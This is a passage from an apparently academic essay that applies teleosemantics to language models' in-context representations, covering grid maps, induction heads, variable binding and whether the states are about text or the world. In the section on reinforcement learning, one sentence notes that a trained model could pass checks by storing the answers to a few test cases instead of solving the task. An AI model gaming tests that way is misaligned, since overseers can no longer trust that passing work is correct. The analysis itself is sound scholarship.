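Switching off just the top two previous-token heads reduced accuracy to below 0.60. Without induction heads, accuracy was lower but still rose as the walk continued, whereas without previous-token heads it levelled off.

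Removing the induction heads left the map intact but cut accuracy by more than half, so the map does not produce the predictions by itself. Removing the previous-token heads damaged both the map and accuracy, which is harder to interpret. The model may need the map in order to predict, or the map and the predictions may both depend on those heads.

Arditi favours the latter explanation and supports it with a simulation that contains no language model. He gave each of the 16 words a list of 4,096 random numbers, then added the average of the neighbouring words' lists to each word's list. Principal component analysis showed a shapeless cloud before this step and clearly showed the grid after it.

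The two-by-two example shows why this works. Long lists of random numbers are almost perpendicular to one another, so if we scale each list to length 1, every pair of words starts at a squared distance of 2. After mixing, the list for "apple" contains all of "apple", half of "sand" and half of "math", and the list for "sand" contains all of "sand", half of "apple" and half of "code". The two now differ by a half in each of four perpendicular directions, so their squared distance is 4 × ¼ = 1. "Apple" and "code" have the same neighbours, so they receive the same additions and stay at a squared distance of 2. The four words now form a square arranged like the grid, and the normalised energy has fallen from 0.67 to 0.5.

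Previous-token heads do something similar. Each time "math" appears in a walk, they add a trace of the word just before it, which is always one of its neighbours. Over many appearances, the average for "math" includes a little of each neighbour. When Arditi plotted the last 200 positions of a walk individually, the positions where "math" followed "plane" tended to lie between the averages for "plane" and "math".

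Park and colleagues considered and rejected a simpler recall explanation, because Llama's accuracy rose more slowly than it would if the model could recall a word's neighbours after meeting the word once or twice. By their formula, the chance that a given word has already appeared after *l* words of text is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l for a graph of n words. For a 16-word graph and 50 words of text this is about 96%, but Llama needed around a thousand words to reach an accuracy of 0.90 on the 16-word grid. Llama may still recall pairs imperfectly and improve with repetition, as the results of switching off heads suggest.

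In the conference abstract, Arditi writes that induction circuits can fully explain the model's performance, but that the map "may be a byproduct" of them. The claim about performance seems too strong, since the model still scored 0.40 without its top 32 induction heads, about twice what guessing would give. Weaker induction heads or something else might account for the difference.

Arditi also notes that real attention heads transform the information they copy instead of simply adding it, that he tested only one task, and that previous-token heads work from the start of a text, whereas the grid appears late. The last is probably the most serious limit. Park and colleagues always averaged over the latest 50 words, so if each position held information only about the word before it, the picture should look much the same after 100 words as after 1,400. Later positions seem to contain additional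 information that the model has gathered from further back. Arditi mentions a possible fuller account by Yang and others, in which information about neighbours spreads gradually through both the text and the layers.

### Changing or erasing the map

Park and colleagues ran a small test of whether changing the map changes the model's predictions. They changed only the first two principal components of the activations of the last word in a walk, which moved the word to another word's place on the map. On the grid, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% when they left the activations alone. Changing three components raised this to 68%. They call this approach rudimentary and conclude only that the map has some causal role.

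But the test is ambiguous. Each word has its own place on the map, so a word's place also identifies the word. Moving "apple" to the place of "code" may therefore make the model treat the current word partly as "code" and recall the words that followed "code" earlier. This would produce the same result whether or not the model used the arrangement as a whole.

Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, tried to reconcile the two sides by erasing the map from the activations. He identified three directions that together contained nearly all of it and removed them throughout texts of 1,500 words. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random directions had no effect. When he also switched off the two main previous-token heads, the losses added up, and without the top 32 the model scored 28% with the map's directions intact and 20% without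 them, where guessing gives 18.8%. He concluded that the map is a significant part of how previous-token heads help the model, though not all of it. (He describes Arditi as having destroyed the geometry by removing induction heads, but it was the removal of previous-token heads that did this.)

The drop of 20 percentage points shows that something in those three directions matters. If neighbour mixing is right, though, the same directions contain part of each position's trace of the word before it, which induction heads need to find the right place in the text. They also help to distinguish the 16 words. Random directions are a weak control, because three out of 4,096 contain almost none of the information the model uses. Ransome found a further sign that the map is built from such traces. When he rearranged the same words on the grid, the map appeared in directions almost unrelated to the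 original ones, as he says neighbour mixing would predict.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) interleaved stretches of a walk on a grid with stretches of a walk on a ring that used the same 16 words. They found both layouts in Llama's activations, in perpendicular directions. They think an induction circuit would have produced a single blend of the two, but this remains a conjecture because they do not report what neighbour mixing would give for two interleaved graphs.

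They also copied the final position's activations from a run on one graph into a run on the other. Copying at layer 30 of 32 transferred 99% of the preference for the first graph's links. This is unsurprising, because the model computes its prediction from those activations. The transferred preference included links that had not appeared in the second text, which they take as evidence against simple recall. But those links had probably appeared in the first text, which was 1,400 words long, so the copied activations may have contained words the model had already recalled from it.

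Kowalyshyn and colleagues got their most interesting result from a gentler change. They averaged the difference between final-position activations on grid walks and on ring walks, then added five times this difference to the activations in new ring walks. This closed about 45% of the gap between the two graphs' preferences, while random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. Adding the difference had much less effect on specific links that the text had not shown. They conclude that the model uses both recall and a representation of the graph. That may be right, but the experiment shows only that activations differ in a useful way between the two *kinds* of graph, not that the model uses a map of sixteen places.

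In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) designed a test that a model could not pass by recalling exact word pairs. They generated text from walks over a hidden four-by-four grid. Each place on the grid had four words with similar meanings, and the text showed one of the four at random on each visit. They withheld certain pairs of words that belonged to neighbouring places. Google's Gemma-2-27B still gave words from the withheld pairs higher scores than words from places that were not neighbours, though it did slightly worse than on pairs it had seen.

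Exact recall cannot explain this. Looser recall might, because the model had already learned in training which words were similar. If one place had animals and the next had foods, the model could learn that foods follow animals without representing the rest of the grid. Hosseini and colleagues did not alter any activations, so their data do not distinguish between these explanations.

### Can a model use the map for anything else?

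Predicting the next step of a walk is a poor test of whether a model uses a map, since a model can do it by recall alone. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues looked for tasks that require more than recall. They call a representation "deployable" in a context if it plays a causal role in the model's response to that context, and "inert" there if, for instance, a researcher can decode it but the model does not use it.

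They tested three of Google's Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13b, an open model, on grids and on straight lines of 16 or 25 words. In the "prefilled" condition, the model's own reply began with the walk, and the model continued it. In the "instruction" condition, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to give the next word at the start of its reply. The only difference was that a few formatting tokens came between the walk and the answer in the instruction condition. The models did well in the prefilled condition and badly in the instruction condition, though the map was as good or slightly better in the instruction condition. Walks of 1,500 words did not help.

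We should expect this if the models were doing the task by recall, because an induction circuit works from the *current* token. In the prefilled condition that token is the last word of the walk, but in the instruction condition it is a formatting token, which carries no information about where the walk stopped.

In the other task, adaptive world modelling, the model sees the walk and then examples of a rule that pairs each word with the word two steps below it on the grid. It must apply the rule to a new word. Paired words never follow each other in the walk, so the model can't answer by recalling consecutive words. The best scores were about 40%, on the four-by-four grid. Lepori and colleagues also tested a one-step rule, for which a model could score 33% on this grid by picking a neighbour at random from the walk.

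Even the 40% for two steps may not depend much on a map. Only eight words on a four-by-four grid have a word two steps below them, and the prompt gave six of these pairs as examples. Those examples contained 12 of the 16 words, and the question contained another. A model that guessed among the three remaining words would be right a third of the time.

When Lepori and colleagues instead gave the models each word's coordinates on the grid, some scored over 75% on the four-by-four grid, so the rule was not the main obstacle. They also found that the words' activations fitted the grid less well in the examples than in the walk. The map had apparently not carried over to the examples, where the task required it.

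They also tried four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash. Some of these did fairly well on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models scored almost perfectly when given the coordinates. All four models date from 2025, and the results may not hold for later ones. The question about activations is also harder to apply to reasoning models, because a model that writes "the words seem to form a four-by-four grid" has put the map into its text, where it can process it like any other sentence.

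In the most important follow-up, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues placed up to 32 worked examples before the question. Each example had its own walk, pairs illustrating the rule (here, two steps to the right) and an answer, and the fruit names were arranged differently on the graph each time. Accuracy rose on all five layouts in all three of the Qwen3 models they studied in most detail. Lepori and colleagues had tried something similar without success, using three examples and the same arrangement of words throughout.

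The worked examples did not improve the map, since linear probes could tell which words were neighbours about equally well with and without them. But the examples moved the map into directions nearly perpendicular to those it occupied without them, and probes trained with examples failed on activations from prompts without them. Matsutani and colleagues then erased the map's directions, retraining the probe and erasing again to remove what was left. Compared with erasing the same number of random directions, this damaged predictions more when the prompt contained worked examples than when it did not.

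So a map that is inert in one prompt may be used in another, and this is the best evidence so far that models use such maps. But Matsutani and colleagues point out that their comparison does not control for other task-relevant information. The directions they erased may contain both the map and something else the model needs, as may have happened in Ransome's experiment.

### What the states inherit

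Under Roloff's condition, the map inherits a function only if its producer performs that function *by* making the map. The previous-token heads are the most likely producer. Training probably favoured the induction circuit for its effect on predictions. If so, these heads have the function of recording at each position which word came just before.

If "math" follows "plane" in the walk, the heads leave a trace of "plane" at the position of "math". This trace is an adapted device, and the walk is the adaptor. When "plane" comes up again, an induction head uses the trace to find "math" and make it more probable. The trace therefore inherits the function of making "math" more probable after "plane". It meets the conditions just as well as the link between blick and 7 does.

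If Arditi is right, the map does not meet these conditions. The previous-token heads would help the model predict neighbours and would also produce a grid-like arrangement of activations, but the arrangement would play no part in the prediction. Similarly, a heart makes a thumping sound as it pumps blood. A doctor can tell from the sound how fast the heart is beating and whether a valve leaks, but the sound has no function because it does not help move the blood. In the same way, a probe could recover the grid from the model's activations even if the grid had no function.

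Another reason to doubt that the map is the right kind of product is that researchers made the picture of the grid by averaging over many positions (and, in Park and colleagues' work, over several prompts). The model need not contain any single state that corresponds to one of these averages. Similarly, if we averaged the angles of all the dances in a beehive over an afternoon, we might get a direction that pointed roughly towards the flowers, even though no bee had danced or followed it.

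The averaging does not settle the question, because an attention head can also combine information from many positions. It could draw on every earlier "math" and compute something like the average. The late appearance of the grid also suggests that single positions come to hold more than a trace of the preceding word. If so, the map may be partly present in individual states, and we would need to know which heads put it there and what later heads do with it.

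Lepori and colleagues' results alone also do not show that the map has no function. A state can have a function that it does not perform on a particular occasion, as the link between dax and 4 does. Whether a state is a by-product depends on what happened during training, not on whether it is inert in one context. A map might be inert in the two-steps-down task and still come from a mechanism that training favoured because maps of this kind improved predictions elsewhere.

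Conversely, even if Matsutani and colleagues are right that worked examples lead a model to use its map, it does not follow that this use is a function of the map. A prompt with 32 demonstrations might lead a model to use a by-product, much as people use their noses to hold up glasses.

On the present evidence, the trace of the previous word inherits a function and the map of the grid probably does not. The case for the trace is fairly strong because researchers have closely studied how the circuit involved works and how it forms in training. The case against the map is weaker. It relies mainly on Arditi's simulation, which shows that the by-product explanation could be true, and on nobody having yet shown that a better explanation is needed.

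### What would reverse the verdict

Two findings together would show that the map inherits a function. The first is that the model uses the map itself. To test this, researchers would have to change how the words are arranged in the activations while leaving intact the traces of preceding words and the information about which word is which. If the model's answers about pairs that never occurred together in the text then followed the altered arrangement, it would be using the map. Matsutani and colleagues' task is well suited to this test because recall cannot solve it, but the change would have to be much more selective than erasing whole directions.

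The other concerns training. The mechanism that builds the map would need to exist partly because such maps improved predictions. This is plausible. Ordinary text contains few random walks over fruit, but it contains many descriptions of buildings, journeys, families and organisations, in which a later sentence depends on how two things are related although no earlier sentence mentions them together. Arditi suggests that changes to representations may matter more to the output when examples in a prompt override a word's usual meaning, as in work by Yona and others, than they do in the grid task. Researchers could train some small models on texts in which indirect relations between things help prediction and others on texts in which they do not, then see whether mechanisms that build maps form only in the first group.

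A mechanism like this would have the relational function of arranging the activations for the things in a text as the text arranges them. The walk would be the adaptor, and the map of "apple", "sand" and the rest would be an adapted device, with the derived function of making correct answers about their positions more likely. The map would have this function even in the prompts where Lepori and colleagues found that models could not use it.

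## Is the inherited content about the text or about the world?

A state that links blick to 7 may inherit the function of making 7 the answer to later questions about blick. Even so, the state could be about either the value of a variable or only the characters "blick = 7" and what tends to follow them. On Millikan's theory, which one it is depends on what the binding mechanism was supposed to match when it built the state. This adaptor must be related to the prompt, but a prompt is at once a string of words, an account of some situation, and evidence of what its writer believed.

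### Candidates for the adaptor

A true news report says that a flood has damaged a bridge and that the council has closed it. In a short story, a girl called Mara hides a key under a blue flowerpot. A model will predict the rest of the blick program, the report or the story better if it has a state that keeps track of the variable, the bridge or the key, respectively. The table lists what such a state might be supposed to match.

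| Candidate | Blick program | True news report | Short story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier words | "blick = 7" | "closed the bridge" | "under the blue flowerpot" |
| Likely next words | "7" after "print(blick)" | Words such as "detour" and "repairs" | "key" after "Mara lifted the flowerpot and picked up the" |
| Situation described | blick is 7 | The bridge is closed | In the story, the key is under the flowerpot |
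| Writer's beliefs | The programmer thinks blick is 7 | The reporter thinks the bridge is closed | The author imagines a key but does not believe in it |
| Actual world | What a computer stores when it runs the program | The bridge is closed | Nothing, since there is no key |

In the news report, the reporter's belief, the situation described and the actual bridge all agree, so we cannot tell from a correct prediction which of them the state is supposed to match. We have to look at cases where they disagree and ask which one past success depended on.

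### Why the bee's dance is about nectar

When a bee dances, the nectar may be a kilometre away. Her dance depends on her nervous system's record of the flight. It probably matches that record at least as closely as it matches the position of the nectar, yet we say the adaptor is the nectar.

Suppose a bee's record places the nectar to the south when it is to the southeast. If she dances according to the record, the other bees fly south and find nothing. If a slip in her dancing happens to cancel the error, they fly southeast and find the nectar. Their success depends on whether the dance matches the nectar's location, whatever the record contains. Matching the record may also be a function of the dance mechanism, but the content of the dance depends on the watching bees' success, so the dance is about the nectar.

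The nectar affects the process at two points. It first causes the record, and later it is either there or not when the bees arrive. Without this second effect, selection could not have favoured dances that match the nectar over dances that merely match the record. So for a language model we can ask whether the bridge, or anything else outside the text, affected success in training other than by affecting the text.

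### What success depends on in pretraining

In pretraining, the main phase of training, a model learns to predict existing texts. Suppose the newspaper made a mistake and the bridge is open. The rest of the article will still mention detours and repairs, so a model whose state matched the actual bridge would predict it less well than a model whose state matched the report. The bee's success, by contrast, depended on matching the world. The bridge affects the model's success only through what the reporter writes, because the token the model has to predict is another of the reporter's words.

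*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) makes a similar point with an example in which Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news hardly spreads and most people go on writing "Warsaw". "Warsaw" is now a mistake if a model's task is to name the capital, but it is still right if the task is to predict the next word. The paper argues that pretraining gives a model only the task of predicting words, because it does not discourage likely continuations that are false.

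This does not settle what each state inside the model is about. The same paper describes a model continuing a text by someone who knows little geography. The model might first retrieve the real capital and then change its answer to one that such a writer would give. The retrieved state could then be about the real capital, even though the model as a whole only has the task of predicting words. To test this, the paper suggests adjusting a model's activations to fit either the real pairs of countries and capitals or the pairs of words that most often occur together. These may differ for countries such as Australia, which people often mention alongside Sydney. If the first adjustment improved the model's predictions more, that would be evidence that the model uses a state that corresponds to real capitals.

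The short story gives a further reason to doubt that the actual world is the adaptor for in-context states. Although there is no key, a state that represents the key as under the flowerpot improves predictions in the same way as a state that represents the bridge as closed. If the same mechanism builds both states, Millikan's rule about generality favours a description of its function that covers both. "Match the situation the text describes" covers both, and it covers the program too.

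It is harder to tell whether the content is about the situation described or about the earlier words, because the words determine the situation. But different words can describe the same situation. A program can give blick the value 7 with "blick = 7", with "blick = 3 + 4", or by setting dax to 7 and then blick to dax. If one mechanism handles all of these, the only description of what it does that fits every case is that it matches the *value*. Wu and colleagues' small transformer handled such cases to some extent, since it followed chains of assignments to a number that never appeared beside the final variable.

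The induction circuit, by contrast, works on random tokens, which describe no situation, so its adaptor is the earlier words. The same is true of the trace that previous-token heads leave at each position in a random walk. If that trace has a content, it is probably something like *the word before this one was "plane"*. So one model can contain some states that are about words and others that are about what the words describe.

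The situation a text describes usually helps more in predicting the text than the writer's beliefs do. Novelists do not believe their stories, and a liar's later sentences usually fit the lie. But the writer's beliefs sometimes help too. A programmer who wrongly thinks that a line changes blick to 9 may add a comment that says so, and a state that matched this mistake could help a model predict the comment. Some mechanisms may therefore have the function of matching what a writer or a character believes, as in Prakash and colleagues' stories about drinks in containers.

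### How much of the world gets into the text

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, gives a precise account of when predicting text requires a model to distinguish between states of the world. Imagine a system that sorts possible states of the world into groups and predicts the next token from the group and the preceding text. The lowest loss it can reach is

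lowest loss = H(Y | C, W) + excess

Here Y is the next token, C is the preceding text and W is the state of the world. H(Y | C, W) is the uncertainty about the next token that would remain even if the system knew the exact state. The excess is the extra loss from putting different states in the same group. It depends on how much writers' next words differ between those states, averaged over the training texts.

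Suppose a bridge is equally likely to be open or closed. After the words "The bridge is", writers put "closed" 90% of the time if it is closed and 10% of the time if it is open, and they put "open" the rest of the time. A system that distinguishes the two states has an average loss of about 0.33 nats. A system that doesn't distinguish them can do no better than give each word a probability of one half, for an average loss of about 0.69 nats. The excess loss is about 0.37 nats. It would be zero if writers used each word equally often whether the bridge was open or closed.

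Dalla Riva proves that the excess is zero exactly when the system groups together only states that the training texts do not distinguish. This supports the idea that pretraining favours keeping track of the world, but only as far as writers keep track of it. If every newspaper wrongly called an open bridge closed, distinguishing it from a closed one would not improve prediction. The theorem concerns the best possible loss, and Dalla Riva says it does not show that ordinary training reaches it. The experiments used small transformers and translated texts such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, with languages standing in for states of the world.

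Dalla Riva also argues that in-context learning does not add to the distinctions a model with fixed weights can make. This is compatible with the kind of new content seen in the blick prompt, because the weights already allow the model to respond differently to "blick = 7" and "blick = 4", and the prompt determines which response it gives.

### Co-occurrence statistics and the contexts of words

Others think that pretrained states are about language itself. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 ICML paper, argues that large language models have serious and neglected difficulty meeting teleosemantics' requirement of a selection history. It concludes that activations in a pretrained model represent co-occurrence statistics, or how often words appear together. It also argues that a system can be competent about the world, at least in understanding it, without having representations directed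 at it.

The claim about co-occurrence is plausible for much of what a model stores in its weights, but a made-up name such as "blick" may have no statistics from training. Within the prompt, it occurs near both 4 and 7, so a count of which words appear together would not favour the right answer by much.

Someone could reply that the relevant statistic is the probability of each possible next token given the whole preceding text. Given the blick prompt, 7 has a high probability. But this is the second row of the table, "likely next words", and it best fits states at the very end of a prompt, which carry the model's prediction to the output. The state that links dax to 4 is available for many different continuations, such as "print(dax)", "print(dax + 1)" or a comment about dax. We could list the probabilities it affects, but what they have in common is that dax is 4. The list would be like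 a chart of every sum for Millikan's adding machine, when a single principle explains all the entries.

*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence that models learn more than how often tokens occur together. Its training data had separate tokens for a thing in the surroundings and for the word that names it. The experimenters measured how much less surprising a word became when the matching environment token came earlier, and compared this improvement with how often the two tokens had occurred in the same 512-token stretch of training text. In transformers, the improvement followed these counts early in training but later depended on something else. In LSTMs, an older kind of network, it stayed small and followed the counts more and more closely. But the environment tokens were still tokens, so the result doesn't show that the models represented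 anything outside the text.

Fintan Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* defends a view of word embeddings that resembles the ICML paper's view of activations. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program learns for each word from the words that appear around it. Mallory argues that its descriptive content consists of facts about the contexts in which the word appears. Mallory classes embeddings as "pushmi-pullyu" representations, Millikan's term for representations that both describe how things are and direct what to do about them. Millikan counts the bee dance as one because it indicates where the nectar is and sends bees there. Mallory also argues that embeddings meet Millikan's requirement for a mapping rule, because changes from one embedding to another correspond to changes in what they represent.

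Whether simple representations are of this double kind is disputed. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if they are, the central claims of teleosemantics imply that all representations are, which would remove one of the reasons for introducing the category.

Mallory's conclusion suits Word2Vec, a well-known method of making embeddings, which Mallory describes in the abstract of a talk at Umeå University as a simple starting point with no attention heads or fine-tuning. Word2Vec learns one fixed list of numbers for each word from the word's neighbours, so the list was supposed to match facts about those neighbours. A transformer's in-context states, however, change from one text to the next, and pretraining favours the mechanisms that build these states because of how they handle each particular text. Mallory's account is therefore easier to extend to the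 trace of a previous word than to the link between blick and 7.

In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant asks what a language model as a whole is a model *of*, in the sense in which scientists use models. Ruyant answers that it represents a class of appropriate texts that its makers have constructed, rather than the structure of a language or, directly, the world. People mostly use it, on this account, to generate fictitious examples of that class. This view is compatible with almost any row of the table, since a model of appropriate texts might well need to track the situations that texts describe.

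### Does human feedback add the world?

Most models that people use have been fine-tuned, meaning they were trained further after pretraining. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023; final version 2026) argue that fine-tuning can give a model's internal states content about the world. They distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from its ultimate functions, which are what it achieves by predicting tokens. Accurately describing the world could be one of these ultimate functions.

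They illustrate the argument with a simplified case of direct preference optimisation, in which developers ask judges which of two answers is more truthful, then adjust the weights to favour the preferred one. Coelho Mollo and Millière say this training favours internal states that carry information about the world *because* those states help to produce true answers. The paper with the Warsaw example agrees, and says the training discourages false answers because they are false.

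Suppose one model is pretrained and then fine-tuned, while another is only pretrained but by coincidence ends up with exactly the same weights. The two models would give identical answers to every prompt. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that, because the models' histories differ, the states that owe their worldly content to fine-tuning in the first model would lack it in the second.

Grindrod (2024) objects that it would be odd if fine-tuning, a fairly minor procedure that is not why models are so impressive, determined whether they have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that having content and performing well are separate matters. Some simple organisms have states with content, and a complex system might perform well without any. This reply is convincing on Millikan's theory, where a function depends on why something lasted and not on how much it contributes. But it does not establish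 that fine-tuning changes what the *binding* mechanism was selected for. That mechanism probably forms in pretraining, and fine-tuning may hardly alter it.

Nectar affects the bee's success directly, but in fine-tuning the facts affect the reward only through what the judges believe. If the judges all think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the training favours "Sydney". This seems to be why the ICML paper holds that fine-tuning redirects a model's representations towards human beliefs rather than towards the world.

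*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu 2023; issue dated 2023, article published in 2026) compares a language model with a frog that catches flies. The frog's ancestors survived because their own states matched the flies around them. The model learns from text, the people who rate its answers set the standards it has to meet, and success gives it only better text. Cojocariu concludes that the model borrows its connection with the world from the raters. In one illustration, settlers take a model trained on Earth to Mars. They soon use "outside" differently, because going outside without equipment is fatal, but the model still suggests stepping outside for some fresh air. It will change only when it has new text to learn from.

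Every derived function is borrowed from a producer, so borrowing alone should not be a problem for Millikan's account. The better question is what the raters' approval depends on. A trainer might teach a dog to find truffles by digging wherever it stops and rewarding it only if there is a truffle. The dog's signal still seems to be about truffles, even though the reward depends on the trainer's judgement, partly because the trainer sells the truffles and would not keep a dog that was often wrong. If the trainer never dug and rewarded the dog for stopping wherever the ground looked promising, the signal would be about what looks promising to the trainer.

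Human feedback lies somewhere between these cases. It is closer to the trainer who digs when judges look up the facts, and closer to the one who does not when they go by how convincing an answer sounds. The argument that the inherited content is about the world is therefore stronger for some kinds of fine-tuning than for others, and to assess it we would need to know how the judges worked.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that people are in much the same position as language models. Most people know about enriched uranium only from others, but their thoughts are still about uranium. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that indirect contact is never enough. But on Millikan's theory, people form beliefs about uranium with mechanisms that were selected because matching the world helped their ancestors to act. Pretraining favours mechanisms because they match texts, so the comparison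 does not show that what those mechanisms produce is about uranium.

Feedback from even careful judges may not change the content of in-context states very much. If a user supplies the news report and asks whether the bridge is closed, a good judge will prefer an answer that agrees with the report. If the user asks where Mara's key is, the judge will prefer "under the flowerpot" to the remark that Mara does not exist. In both cases the feedback, like pretraining, rewards matching the situation described. It rewards matching the actual world mainly when the model answers from what it learned in training, or when the judge wants it to correct a mistake in the prompt.

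### Training on real results

Some newer training has a counterpart to the nectar's second effect. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and the training program adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. Measuring success doesn't have to depend on anyone's opinion. If the task is to write code, a computer can run it and check the output.

Suppose a program sets blick to 7, includes the comment "blick is now 9", and then prints blick. A careless tutorial might give 9 as the output, but running the program prints 7. Rewarding a model for the real output therefore favours a state that matches what the program does, even where the writer was wrong. Pretraining on well-tested code would usually favour the same state, but only because most writers report the output correctly.

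The difference is larger when a model acts on a computer over many steps. Suppose a command returns the message "settings file not found", and the model builds a state from this message in its context. The file does exist, but the command looked in the wrong folder. If the model accepts the message and creates a new file, the program it is trying to repair will still fail, and the model will get no reward. The file affects both the message and the success of the repair, just as the nectar affects both the bee's record and the other bees' search. If this kind of training shaped the mechanisms that build and use such states, the states are good candidates for being about the file and not just the message.

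Coelho Mollo and Millière draw a similar distinction between robots. In SayCan, a language model divided an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps that a robot could carry out. Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that the robot gave the model's states any content about the world, because the robot's successes and failures played no part in training the model. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, they contrast such systems with newer ones, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and movements. They argue that at least some internal states in these newer systems persist because they help the robot choose actions that have the intended result.

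A close parallel to the blick example comes from a 2020 study by Hill and colleagues. An agent in a simulated three-dimensional room looked at unfamiliar objects and received a sentence such as "This is a dax" for each. The experimenters then moved the objects, told the agent to pick up a dax, and rewarded it if it succeeded. If the agent stores the new name in its activations rather than its weights, the state that links "dax" to the object has a function much like the bee dance's. The mechanism that produced this state was reinforced when the agent ended up with the right object, so the adaptor includes the object as well as the sentence. The object is simulated, but it is still distinct from the words about it.

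A model trained in this way may still have states that are not about the world. The training rewards whatever passes the check, and if the check consists of a few test cases, a program that stores the answers to those cases does as well as a correct one. Reinforcement learning may also leave the binding mechanism much as it was and mainly change the later layers that use its products. This might still be enough to make those products about the world, because on Millikan's theory content depends on how the consumers, here the later layers, succeeded. A mechanism from pretraining could gain a function later, just as feathers may have kept animals warm before they helped any of them to fly. To show that this had happened, researchers would need evidence that the later training would have removed or changed the mechanism if it had not matched real results.

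Coelho Mollo and Millière raise two further problems about such systems. When a model works with tools and an external memory, it is unclear whether the content belongs to the model, to its temporary states or to the whole arrangement. And because training rewards differ so much from the pressures that shaped human thought, the states may match features of the world for which we have no concept, in which case the rows of the table would be only approximations.

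### What "true in this context" would mean

For a model whose binding mechanisms formed in pretraining, the inherited content is most plausibly about the situation the text describes. If a news report says a bridge is closed, the content of the state built from it would then be something like *the bridge is closed, according to this text*. This content is true even if the newspaper was wrong. If the model misread the report and represented the bridge as open, the state would be false even if the bridge really was open.

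The state need not contain anything like the thought "according to this text". A beaver's tail slap means that there is danger here and now, but no part of the slap stands for *here* or *now*. The time and place of the slap determine when and where the danger is. Similarly, the run in which a state occurs can determine which situation the state is about. The same pattern of activity could mean in one run that a bridge is closed according to a newspaper, and in another that a bridge is closed in a novel.

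The sentence a model prints may have a different content from the state that led to it. Grindrod suggests judging the words models produce by theories of linguistic content, including Millikan's, rather than theories of mental content. A sentence such as "The bridge is closed" consists of English words with established uses, and its consumers include drivers who want to cross the river. The sentence helps them only if the bridge is closed. So the sentence can be false while the state behind it is true, just as a court interpreter can correctly translate a false statement.

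The answer affects how we should interpret a probe that appears to detect truth. Suppose researchers find a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones, such as "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Spain". They then have a long conversation in which the model plays someone who believes the Earth is flat, and by the end the probe classifies "The Earth is flat" as true. If the direction stands for truth in the world, the model now represents something false. If it stands for truth in the situation the context describes, the probe's reading changed because that situation changed, and the model's state is accurate.

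The original test statements cannot distinguish between these interpretations, because what is true in the world and what is true in the context normally agree when the context says nothing unusual. Changing the context separates them, but this only shows which one the direction follows. Which one it is *supposed* to follow depends on which one explains why training kept the mechanism. If the mechanism comes from pretraining, the explanation is probably truth in the context, and a lie detector built on this direction could classify a false statement as true because it fitted the conversation.

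## When is an in-context state false, and when is it only malformed or unused?

If the state a model builds from "blick = 7, dax = 4, print(blick)" is about the situation the text describes, it is true when it links blick to 7. But we cannot tell from the answer alone whether the state is true. A model that prints 4 may have linked blick to the wrong value, or made the right link and then looked up the wrong variable. A model that prints 7 may still mislead the user if the user copied the program incorrectly. The table gives the verdicts that seem to follow from Millikan's theory.

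| What goes wrong | Answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The user misremembers the program, which really sets blick to 9 | 7 | The state is true of the text, but the user's statement is false |
| The model links blick to 4, the value of dax | 4 | The state is false |
| The model links blick to 7, but a later step fetches the value of dax | 4 | The state is true but does not do its job |
| The prompt is very unlike the training data | Could be anything | The state may be true, false or malformed, depending on which conditions the prompt lacks |

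### A false statement in the prompt

Suppose a user writes "In my program, blick is 7 and dax is 4. What does print(blick) show?", but the program sets blick to 9. In *The Language–Thought Partnership*, Millikan says that the function of indicative sentences, the ordinary form for making statements, is roughly to produce true beliefs in the hearer. The user's first sentence cannot produce a true belief about blick, because blick is not 7.

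But the model's state matches the text. Like a state built from a mistaken news report, it is true if the binding mechanism's function is to match the situation described, though it would be false if training on real results had given the mechanism the function of matching the program itself.

Even then, nothing would have gone wrong inside the model. Roloff distinguishes a malfunction from a failure caused by unsuitable surroundings. A coffee machine, for example, may be broken or may just have no coffee in it. A model would be broken in this sense if a copying error changed some of its weights, or if a researcher switched off some of its attention heads. A false prompt leaves the model intact but removes a condition it needs to give the user a correct answer.

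### A link to the wrong value

Now suppose the text is correct but the model gives blick a tag that matches 4. This state can be false only if it is supposed to match the text.

Many things belong to a category because of what they are supposed to do. In *In Defense of Proper Functions*, Millikan describes a can opener that will not open any can but is still a can opener. She also recalls Christopher Robin's description of his train brake: "It's a very good brake, but it hasn't worked yet". The broken can opener does not belong to its category because it resembles working ones. A can opener built on a new principle may look like no earlier can opener, and a piece of driftwood may look exactly like an oar without being one.

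Millikan distinguishes defective items from borderline ones. A monograph may be a borderline case of a book without being a defective book. Conversely, a state that links blick to 4 can be fully a record of blick's value and still be wrong. Items that inherit their functions qualify by how they were produced, and their production need only approximate the Normal way, "in some undefined degree", as Millikan puts it in the 1984 rule that Roloff quotes. The model made the faulty link with its usual binding mechanism, from the usual kind of text, so the link qualifies as a record of blick's value.

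The content of an in-context state depends on its form, that is, on which name it links to which value, and the function it inherits does not settle that content. Given the text "blick = 7", the mechanism passes on the function of making 7 the answer. If that function fixed the content, the state would mean that blick is 7, and would be true, even if it linked blick to another value.

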